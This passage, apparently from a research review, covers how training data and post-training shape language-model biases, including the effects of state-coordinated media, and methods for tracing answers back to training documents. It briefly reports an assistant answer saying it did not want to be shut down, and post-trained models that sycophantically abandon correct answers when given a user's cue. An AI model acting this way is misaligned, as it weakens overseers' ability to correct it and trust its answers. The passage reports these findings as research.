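To test whether commercial models had trained on similar text, the researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorized if the continuation was nearly identical to the original. Three OpenAI models and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

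The state phrases weren't easier to guess than ordinary ones. In CulturaX, only 6% of their openings had a single recorded continuation, compared with 44% for ordinary phrases. But some of the memorized phrases are slogans, such as one listing the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences". A model could have learned such a slogan from a university website without training on any of the newspaper articles. Completing a slogan also doesn't show whether the official wording affected the model's opinions.

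### Adding state media to a model's training

To test that effect, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, in its version with 13 billion weights, and continued its pretraining on Chinese text. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no state-coordinated media. They trained three copies, each on a different corpus:

- scripted news articles
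- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, with similar topics, years and lengths
- ordinary Chinese web text from CulturaX, with similar lengths and with anything resembling state-coordinated media removed

The two comparison corpora rule out different explanations. If any Chinese text made the model more favourable to China, the web text should have the same effect as the scripted news. If the cause were news about Chinese politics or the general tone of a controlled press, the unscripted articles should also have that effect.

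The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples and saved a checkpoint after every 6,400. They gave every checkpoint, and the original model, the same short fine-tuning in English so that it could answer questions. Then they asked 144 questions in Chinese about China and had GPT-4o compare the retrained model's answer with the original's and choose the more favourable one. If the added text had no effect, the retrained model's answer should be chosen about half the time.

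After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 examples of web text both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

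The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. English answers also shifted, but less. Results with Llama 3.1 were similar.

This study provides the strongest causal evidence of the six because the researchers chose the training text and kept the rest of the procedure the same, so differences between the three copies should come from the text. It is somewhat uncertain which feature of the text is responsible, since the researchers matched the two sets of news articles only on broad topics. The confidence intervals reflect variation between questions but not between repeated training runs.

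The experiment is much less informative about the size of the effect in a commercial model. The added text came last in pretraining, and models tend to retain recent text better than earlier text. It also came in one block, whereas a commercial developer would mix it with trillions of tokens from other sources. Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text that could counter it. To save computing power, the researchers also used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

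Post-training also influences the size of the effect. The English fine-tuning used about 6,700 examples and no preference training, far less than a commercial assistant gets. The effect was smaller when the researchers translated the same examples into Chinese. This fits Graf and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning removed much of a planted preference for one company over another. Many of the differences could also be slight, because a win rate of 80% measures how often an answer is more favourable, not by how much.

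### The same question in Chinese and English

If state media affects commercial models in a similar way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English, because a model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which prompt, chose the more favourable answer in each pair. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

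The researchers repeated the test with more models, using a language model as the judge. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. The larger models had a bigger gap between languages. The same pattern appeared with 952 questions from real users that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. These models date from 2024 or earlier, though Waight and colleagues have rerun some of their tests on newer ones.

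Unlike the Llama 2 experiment, these tests measure the products people use, but they can't identify the cause of the difference. Chinese writers may praise their government more than English-language writers do, even when they aren't following a script. A model might also infer the user's nationality from the language of a question and adjust its answer, possibly because of post-training. The comparison with questions about other countries makes a general translation problem less likely, but it doesn't rule out either explanation.

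State control can also work by removing text. If censors delete criticism before a crawler reaches it, the remaining Chinese web is more favourable to the government, even if none of it matches a script. The language gap would include this effect, but a search for copied phrases can't detect it.

The English answers aren't a neutral baseline either, so the gap could mean that the Chinese answers are too favourable, the English ones too harsh, or both.

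### Press freedom in 37 countries

Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, which makes it more likely that its own media supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked two GPT and two Claude models about 134 questions per country on its government, institutions and leaders, in the national language and in English.

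For countries with less press freedom, as measured by Reporters Without Borders, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than answers in English. For countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language. The relationship mostly disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead, so the cause isn't just that models write more positively in certain languages. The relationship held with other measures of media freedom, and mostly held with Spanish or Chinese in place of English.

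But countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Some of their languages have much less text online, so a few sources could have a large influence whether or not a government controls them. People may also avoid criticizing their leaders online for fear of punishment, an effect of political repression rather than of state media. And the comparison covers only 37 countries, with six in the lowest category for press freedom.

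### Ranking the evidence

Of the three kinds of evidence, experiments that change the training text best establish a cause. The Llama 2 experiment shows that training on scripted news can make a model more favourable to the Chinese government, and that it has a larger effect than training on similar unscripted news.

The training data for Olmo-7B and Olmo 3 is known, so a correlation between a model's answers and its own corpus can show that a slant in the answers was already in the data. It can't show which documents contributed to the slant. The gender result, which covers 220 occupations, is stronger evidence than the other result, which covers eight issues.

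Searching a stand-in corpus provides the weakest evidence, because it can't show that a developer kept the text in its training data. Phrase-completion tests strengthen that evidence by showing that a commercial model was trained on at least some of the same wording.

This order changes if the aim is to explain a particular chatbot's answers, because the best-controlled experiment used the model least like a commercial one. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. That seems reasonable for the direction of the effect in Chinese. The studies give weaker support for any estimate of its size, because none measures how much of the gap between Chinese and English answers would remain without the state's text. Measuring that would require training the same model from scratch with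 and without the 3.1 million matching documents, then giving both versions the same post-training.

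## Whether bias comes from pretraining or from later training

If a developer keeps a base model and redoes its post-training, a bias learned in pretraining should remain, while one that came from fine-tuning examples or preference data should change with that data. A developer who blames the wrong stage may train a new base model unnecessarily, or fine-tune again and get the same bias. Studies of this question seem to contradict each other, partly because they use "bias" for different measurements.

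### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, the errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people. One is the framing effect, where someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to an equivalent one with a 10% mortality rate. The researchers scored a model by comparing its answers to two versions of a question. To test anchoring, for example, they asked how much of a budget to allocate, either directly or after first asking whether the share should be above 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the model errs in the same direction as people.

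Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Olmo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two datasets, a design they call cross-tuning. One dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations and was originally used for Olmo-7B. The other, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks and was originally used for T5. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which made 12 models. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases if the biases come from the fine-tuning data, while models built on the same base model should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

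The results are clearest for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero, while the original fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 for Olmo and 0.50 for T5. In the swapped experiment, all six Olmo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above it, some only slightly, whichever dataset they had trained on. So the direction of the bias depended on the base model, even though the bias barely showed before fine-tuning.

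To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a list of 32 numbers, its bias vector, and measured the distances between these vectors. They then asked whether models were closer to others with the same base model or to others with the same fine-tuning data. The silhouette score summarizes this. If *a* is a model's average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance to the other group, its score is

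$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the grouping hardly matters.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| A clustering algorithm (k-means) | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 |

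Grouping by base model worked as well as the grouping an algorithm found without information about the models' training. When the researchers tested both groupings against shuffled labels, the grouping by base model was statistically significant and the grouping by fine-tuning data was not. But the base-model score of 0.104 is still low, and models with different base models were only about 12% further apart than models with the same one. With more detailed vectors, which scored individual scenarios, both groupings were significant, at 0.066 for base models and 0.034 for fine-tuning data. Pretraining therefore mattered more in this experiment, but fine-tuning data mattered too.

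Chance also had a large effect on individual biases. Three copies of T5 that differed only in their random seed scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring one's own group. Anyone comparing one run of each model could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the data.

The training method used by Itzhak and colleagues may make pretraining look more influential than it is. Like Waight and colleagues, they saved computing power with LoRA, which trains only added weights. They added many weights to approximate full fine-tuning, and their models recovered at least 85% of the original versions' improvement on a general knowledge test. The models reproduced the biases less closely, with T5 trained on Flan averaging 0.10 for belief bias, against 0.50 for Google's fully fine-tuned version. A method that changes the model less should leave more of the base model's influence in place.

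The researchers also examined six fully fine-tuned models that other groups had built on Llama 2 and Mistral. Grouping them by base model again worked better, scoring 0.096 against 0.014. This makes it less likely that LoRA explains the whole result. However, there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even the best grouping would come up by chance one time in ten. The experiment also can't attribute the biases to the pretraining text alone, because T5 and Olmo-7B differ in size and architecture as well as in their corpora.

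### Gender in Olmo 3's stories

The gender study by Thaler and colleagues found that Olmo-7B leaned male before post-training and female afterwards. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a similar change in the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. They prompted four checkpoints (the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning) to write short stories about people in 15 occupations. The prompts gave the person's occupation and whether they had been to university, but not their gender. Another model labelled the main character in each of the 9,600 stories as male, female or unstated. It was 90.5% accurate on similar stories whose prompts had specified a gender.

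Each later checkpoint was more likely than the base model to write about a woman. Gadhia and colleagues report the change in the odds of a woman (the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man). The last two columns of the table convert these changes into percentages for two hypothetical occupations.

| Checkpoint | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model (95% interval) | Share of women if the base model's was 50% | Share of women if the base model's was 10% |
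|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 (1.72 to 3.11) | 70% | 20% |
| Preference training | 2.77 (1.65 to 4.65) | 73% | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 (2.14 to 4.62) | 76% | 26% |

The intervals overlap heavily, so the study gives clear evidence of a rise from the base model but much weaker evidence of further rises at the last two stages.

The differences between occupations were far larger than those between checkpoints. The odds of a woman were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, while for a carpenter they were less than a hundredth of the artist's. The calculation behind these figures has the form

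$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\text{constant}+\text{stage}+\text{occupation}+\text{other factors}$$

where *p* is the probability that the character is a woman. The stage term raises or lowers every occupation together, and the occupation term sets their order. This is a convenient way to separate the overall **level** of a bias from its **pattern**. Post-training raised the level, while the pattern stayed much the same.

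The formula assumes that post-training multiplies the odds by the same amount in every occupation, so it can't be used to prove that the pattern persisted. The evidence is in the separate rates for each checkpoint, where male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have female characters. In most other occupations, the model wrote about women more often than US labour statistics would suggest, and this gap grew after post-training.

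When the prompt did specify a gender, post-training affected stories about men and women differently, in a way that counting female characters would not reveal. Stories about men became much more varied in content at every stage. Stories about women became somewhat more varied after supervised fine-tuning, but after the later stages they were no more varied than the base model's.

### A shift that the public data do not explain

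Olmo 3 should be one of the easiest models for tracing the cause of such a shift, because its fine-tuning examples are public. Gadhia and colleagues counted about 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male words in them, a female surplus of 7.7%. That difference seems far too small to explain why the odds of a female character more than doubled. Mentions of the 15 occupations mostly leaned male, so they would be expected to cause the opposite shift. The researchers conclude that neither count explains the result.

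The cause may still be in the data, since the counts could have missed the relevant part. The occupation count used the users' messages, not the answers that the model learns to imitate. If users mention male engineers but the answers contain many invented stories about female ones, this count would show mostly men while the model learned to write about women. The overall word count also includes every "her" in a summary or a translation, where the writer had no choice of gender. A more useful count would cover only answers that introduce a new character whose gender the prompt leaves open.

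The audit may also have left out a large set of examples, because Gadhia and colleagues examined only the conversational version's own fine-tuning data, not the reasoning version's data that it builds on. They didn't audit the preference data either, but that data couldn't explain a shift already present after supervised fine-tuning.

Alternatively, fine-tuning may have brought out something the model had already learned. The base model already gave nearly all of the 84 occupations on the researchers' longer list a higher share of women than the labour statistics do. Its midtraining mix included instructions and model-written text, so it may have learned how other models tend to write fiction. Fine-tuning could then have strengthened those tendencies by making it write more like an assistant and less like a web page, even if women were not overrepresented in the fine-tuning examples.

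Part of the shift may come from the prompts, as in Thaler and colleagues' study. The first and largest increase coincides with a change in the prompt, from a description for the model to continue to an instruction to write a story.

Because every example is available, researchers can test these explanations, but they can't establish any of them just by reading the data. The most direct test would be to swap the genders of invented characters in the fine-tuning answers, repeat the fine-tuning from the same base model, and see whether the stories change. Until someone does this, the cause remains unknown.

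### Which stage changes a model's stated opinions

For political opinions, counting the fine-tuning data can work much better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains tasks and answers written by a model. They then gave the models preference training. At each checkpoint, they asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and GPT-4o labelled each answer's stance on the topic as supporting, neutral or opposed.

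Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. On immigration, fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers by 38 percentage points, and the share was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. These changes match the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. This comparison is much more direct than comparing counts of gendered words with a model's choice of character, because the researchers labelled the position taken in training examples related to their questions.

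This experiment also fine-tunes different base models on different datasets, but unlike in cross-tuning, the models came to resemble others fine-tuned on the same data. Llama and Qwen both became more neutral after WildChat and more supportive after Alpaca. Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies measured different things. Itzhak and colleagues measured how an irrelevant detail changes a model's judgement, which neither of their datasets was likely to teach directly. Bhatia and colleagues measured the position a model states, which it can copy from the many positions in fine-tuning answers.

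Preference training usually had less effect than supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms on two popular datasets and concluded that preference training rarely changes the opinions set by supervised fine-tuning. In their own results on immigration, however, the SimPO algorithm raised the share of supportive responses by 18 points, slightly more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had.

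The effect is generally small, probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets tend to take the same position and differ mainly in style or length, so training on them does little to change the positions the model expresses. To test this, the researchers made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With supportive answers marked as preferred, an algorithm called DPO raised the small Llama model's share of supportive answers on immigration by 53 points. PPO, which penalizes the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, had almost no effect.

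In the Olmo models, too, the effect of preference training depends on what the preference pairs contrast. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that in the conversational Olmo 3.1, a preference for harmless options stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply during preference training. The reasoning model Olmo 3 Think did not acquire this preference, although it went through the same sequence of stages. The conversational model's preference data rank answers to users, while the reasoning model's data compare strong and weak reasoning. The name of a training stage therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will change a particular bias.

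### Pattern, level and expression

Evidence that pretraining matters most comes mainly from studies of patterns. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints with sentence pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". A model shows a stereotype if it gives the first sentence a higher probability. In a small OLMo 2 model, this preference grew most sharply in the first 6.8% of pretraining and changed little afterwards. Early in pretraining, it also began to correlate with how often the stereotyped words occurred together in the corpus.

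Yahia and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Stereotypes were strongest for gender, then profession, then race, both before and after post-training. After post-training, the preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. The researchers also disrupted the words that trigger a stereotype in the post-trained model, then restored parts of its internal activity. Activity copied from the base model brought back the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did, which suggests that the two models represent stereotypes in much the same way. Political positions seem to follow a similar pattern. Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way across policy issues as its post-trained versions.

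A model can also retain a bias that does not appear in its ordinary answers, so researchers need to measure the expression of a bias separately from its presence. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the post-trained model described the policy neutrally. Tam had earlier used tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the post-trained model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. After post-training, scores along this direction covered less than a quarter of the base model's range, but pushing the activity along it could still produce partisan text. This suggests that post-training suppressed the partisan writing without removing what the model had learned. The evidence covers one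 model, and because the direction comes from the post-trained version, scores along it may not measure partisanship in the same way for the base model.

The strongest evidence against a pretraining origin comes from *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026). Bladon and Bent described conflicts between two countries and asked seven pairs of base and post-trained models which country had acted more justifiably. Qwen 2.5's base model was close to even on China, but its post-trained version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

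Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their base models may have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. The belief-bias result makes this a serious possibility, because those base models also looked neutral but determined the direction of the bias after fine-tuning. The response format also affected the post-trained Qwen model, which picked China about as often as the other country when it explained its reasoning before choosing. To find out where the preference for China came from, researchers could train another company's base model on Qwen's post-training data, but Alibaba hasn't published enough of its post-training for this.

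New post-training on an old base model should therefore leave the pattern of a stereotype largely intact, though its level and expression may change greatly. Gender bias in Olmo fits this well. Whether political opinions do is less clear, because Bhatia and colleagues didn't study pretraining or report whether fine-tuning preserved the order of topics from most to least supported.

Retraining from new random weights on the same corpus won't necessarily remove the pattern either. Yahia and colleagues compared ten small Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. On one of the two tests, the models' overall stereotype scores varied by no more than 4 percentage points. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points, so individual biases can change considerably even when the overall score changes little.

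### When one stage shapes the other

Pretraining can also influence the scoring used in post-training. Developers often decide which outputs to reinforce by using a reward model, which is a language model adapted to score answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Llama favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found similar differences when they trained their own reward models under identical conditions. A developer who replaces the preference data but builds the new reward model on the same base model could therefore carry over some of the old bias.

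Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested whether a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, made models abandon a correct answer. Post-trained models from five families did this thousands of times. In four of the families, the base model did so less than 4% as often as the post-trained model, which suggests that post-training is mostly responsible. Llama's base model, for example, did so 11 times, compared with about 5,950 for its post-trained version. Later training may also influence pretraining when a developer uses an assistant to prepare the next corpus.

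Qwen 2.5 was the exception. Its base model gave way about 5,580 times, compared with 3,680 for the post-trained version. Alibaba had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, but their comparison can't test it. If this is the cause, a behavior that one generation acquired in post-training became part of the next generation's base model, and replacing only the newer model's post-training might not remove it.

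## Methods for tracing an answer back to training documents

Someone who asks where a model got an answer may want to know which training documents contain or support it, or which documents the developer would have to remove to change it, and these can be different documents.

Suppose 500 web pages give the wrong birthday, 3 July, for a certain scientist, and a model repeats it. All 500 pages support the answer, and a search of the corpus would find them. If the developer removed one page and retrained the model, it would almost certainly give the same answer because the other 499 pages would remain. Each page therefore has little or no influence on its own, although removing all 500 would probably change the answer. A page can also influence an answer without supporting it. For example, a list of other people's birthdays might make "3 July" slightly more probable without mentioning the scientist.

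Researchers use the word "attribution" for both relations, and a method that is good at finding one can be poor at finding the other.

### Matching the model's words

The simplest method looks for the model's own wording in its corpus. OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's models within seconds. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

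1. Find every passage in the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. Passages can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive passages. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of a passage's tokens and keeps the passages with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
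3. Fetch up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts the words a document shares with the prompt and answer, and gives rare words more weight.

The largest OLMo 2 model was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, too many to scan for each answer. The tool therefore uses an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. Looking up a phrase takes about 40 steps, because each step halves the part of the list left to search. Tracing an answer took 4.46 seconds on average in a test on 98 conversations. The machine needed 40 terabytes of fast disk but no graphics processors.

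In one example, the model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace showed pages with the same words, and the user could open one and judge whether to trust it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. Many matches are only loosely related to the answer. GPT-4o gave the top-ranked documents an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

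The method also works less well when wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's ranking score was about 30 to 45 points below a competing method's, because each new name interrupts the match.

Text matching is even less useful for tracing a bias. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by an OLMo 2 model. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's preliminary reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decision is presumably the shortest part, which would account for some of the difference. But a one-word decision such as "acceptable" would match a huge number of documents anyway, none of which would show why the model chose it.

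### Finding the document that states a fact

When a model paraphrases a fact, a tracing method has to match meaning instead of wording. This is difficult to test with real facts because they appear in so many places. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) therefore had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They trained nine open-weight models on these articles and rewritten versions of them, then asked five short questions about each article. Given a model's answer, a tracing method succeeded if the right article or a valid rewrite was among its first ten suggestions.

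The collection also contained decoys, which kept an article's topic, name and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. The researchers varied the questions, for example by putting them in a role-play or asking them indirectly.

| Form of the question | Best of eleven text-search methods | Li and colleagues' trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
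| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Content words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| **Average** | **37.3%** | **52.2%** |

The ranker is a small network that learns to match answers with articles, using text and the model's internal activity. Its training included decoys as examples of wrong matches. The comparison gives text search an advantage because the middle column shows the best of the eleven methods for each model and form of question, and an investigator wouldn't know in advance which method would do best.

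Some of the failures on indirect questions may come from the models rather than the ranker, since an answer that misses the point of a question may have no source article. But the ranker also missed the source of the answer for almost a quarter of the plain questions, in a collection hundreds of thousands of times smaller than a real corpus. It also has to learn from answers with known sources, which are easy to get for invented articles but not for ordinary web text. Li and colleagues present a high rank as evidence that an article supports an answer, not as a definitive claim about what caused the answer.

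### Influence functions

Influence functions come from statistics, where they date from the 1970s. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training document counted for slightly more or less, without training the model again. The influence of a document *z* on an output *f* is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

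- θ is the full list of the model's weights after training.
- *f* is the quantity to explain, such as the log probability of the answer "3 July". Its gradient, ∇*f*, lists how much *f* would change if each weight rose slightly.
- *L*(*z*, θ) is the model's loss on document *z*, which is high if the model gives the document's words a low probability. Its gradient, ∇*L*, shows how the document pulls on each weight.
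- *H* is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss over the whole corpus. It measures how firmly the corpus holds the weights in place. Multiplying by its inverse converts a document's pull into the distance the weights would actually move.

In a corpus of *N* documents, adding a second copy of *z* should change *f* by about 𝓘/*N*, and removing *z* should change it by about −𝓘/*N*.

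For example, suppose a model's only weight is the average height of 100 people, 170 cm, and the loss for each person is half the squared difference between their height and the model's weight. *H* is then 1. For a new person who is 190 cm tall, ∇*L* is −20, so the influence on the average is 20 and the predicted change is 20/100, or 0.2 cm. The true change is 0.198 cm.

### Approximations for large models

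For a language model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, too many to store, and it might not have an inverse. The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the weights, but developers usually stop earlier, and many settings may fit the corpus equally well.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used several approximations to apply the method to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. They first replaced *H* with *G* + λ*I*, where *G* is a related matrix that never has negative curvature and λ is a small number added along its diagonal to guarantee an inverse. They then simplified *G* with EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's part of *G* from two much smaller matrices. These describe the signals entering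 the layer and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that part of *G* would have 281 trillion entries if written out in full, while each of the smaller matrices has about 17 million.

The method still requires computing a gradient for every candidate document, so Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the corpus. They also left out some layer types and all of post-training.

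Replacing *H* changes the meaning of the score, which now describes the effect of giving one document slightly more weight in training, with a penalty that keeps the model's parameters and its other outputs close to where they were. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study grammar, therefore interprets a score as the response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

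Grosse and colleagues traced an assistant's answer that it didn't want to be shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its subject. In a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Influence was generally spread over many passages, so even a perfect list of the top ten would leave out most of the influence.

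In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched an entire corpus with a method called TrackStar. It compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, stores the result and reuses it for every later question. It also scales the gradients to the same length, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise rank near the top. For a model with 8 billion weights and a corpus of 365 million passages, the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

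### How far support and influence differ

Chang and colleagues traced 5,415 facts through that corpus using TrackStar and BM25, a plain word search that doesn't use the model. They scored each method by the rank of the first passage that stated the fact, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. BM25 did much better, averaging 0.687 compared with 0.338 for TrackStar. It had a supporting passage in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

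To measure influence, the researchers gave the finished model one more training step on each of the top ten passages and checked how much the probability of the correct answer rose. TrackStar's passages raised it by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. In a similar test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for the sentences listed as stating the fact.

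This test suits TrackStar very well because a training step moves the weights along a passage's gradient, and TrackStar chooses the passages whose gradients line up best with the answer's. The test also adds text at the end of training, which may not show what would have happened if that text had been left out from the start.

The passages TrackStar ranks as most influential don't always state the fact in question. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top-ranked passage was about the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For a question about one man's native language, it was a passage saying he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess without stating it. Chang and colleagues found that the most influential passages stated the fact more often for larger models and for models trained longer.

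In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2-type model on English Wikipedia, then trained a second one without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If either part was fairly rare, they also removed the sentences that named it alone. They tested both models on 3,221 facts, each with at least ten supporting sentences in the full corpus.

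Accuracy fell only from 20.5% (about 660 facts) to 17.3% (557 facts). The second model lost 261 facts that the first had learned, so it must also have gained around 160. The paper attributes these gains to the multiple-choice format. With Warsaw removed from the corpus, for example, it no longer competes with Prague as an answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

About 400 of the facts the first model had learned therefore survived the removal. The filter may have missed some names, and the model may have guessed other answers from related text. Similarly, a developer who deletes every page that search software finds for a false claim could find that a retrained model still repeats it.

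The 261 lost facts are a good test for influence functions, because the model demonstrably needed the removed text to learn them. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three versions of the method. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences named both parts of the fact. In the version they examined most closely, 19% named both parts and 66% named only one. These partial matches aren't necessarily errors, since sentences about Paris alone may teach a model that Paris is a likely answer. Unlike in Chang and colleagues' study, BM25 did worse than the best influence method, but the task was to find sentences that favoured the right answer over a wrong one. BM25 improved substantially when it searched for the right answer alone.

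### Predicting the effect of removal

A more general test is to remove random sets of training examples, retrain, and compare the actual changes with the predicted ones. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 retrained models, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and measuring the effect on 50 test passages. A correlation of 1 would mean a method ranked the effects perfectly.

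| Method | What it uses | Correlation with the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The two methods that researchers have applied to large pretrained models are at the bottom. Their scores carry some information, but they poorly predict what would happen if a developer deleted the documents.

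Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They give every training example *i* an importance weight *w*ᵢ of 1 and calculate exactly how the final output would respond to a small change in it. The calculation works backwards through the training run, reloads the model's state at each step and adds up the contributions. The predicted output after removing a set of examples *S* is

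$$f(\text{without } S)\;\approx\; f(\text{all data})-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

In a test that removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the correlation was 0.97. Earlier methods did no better than chance.

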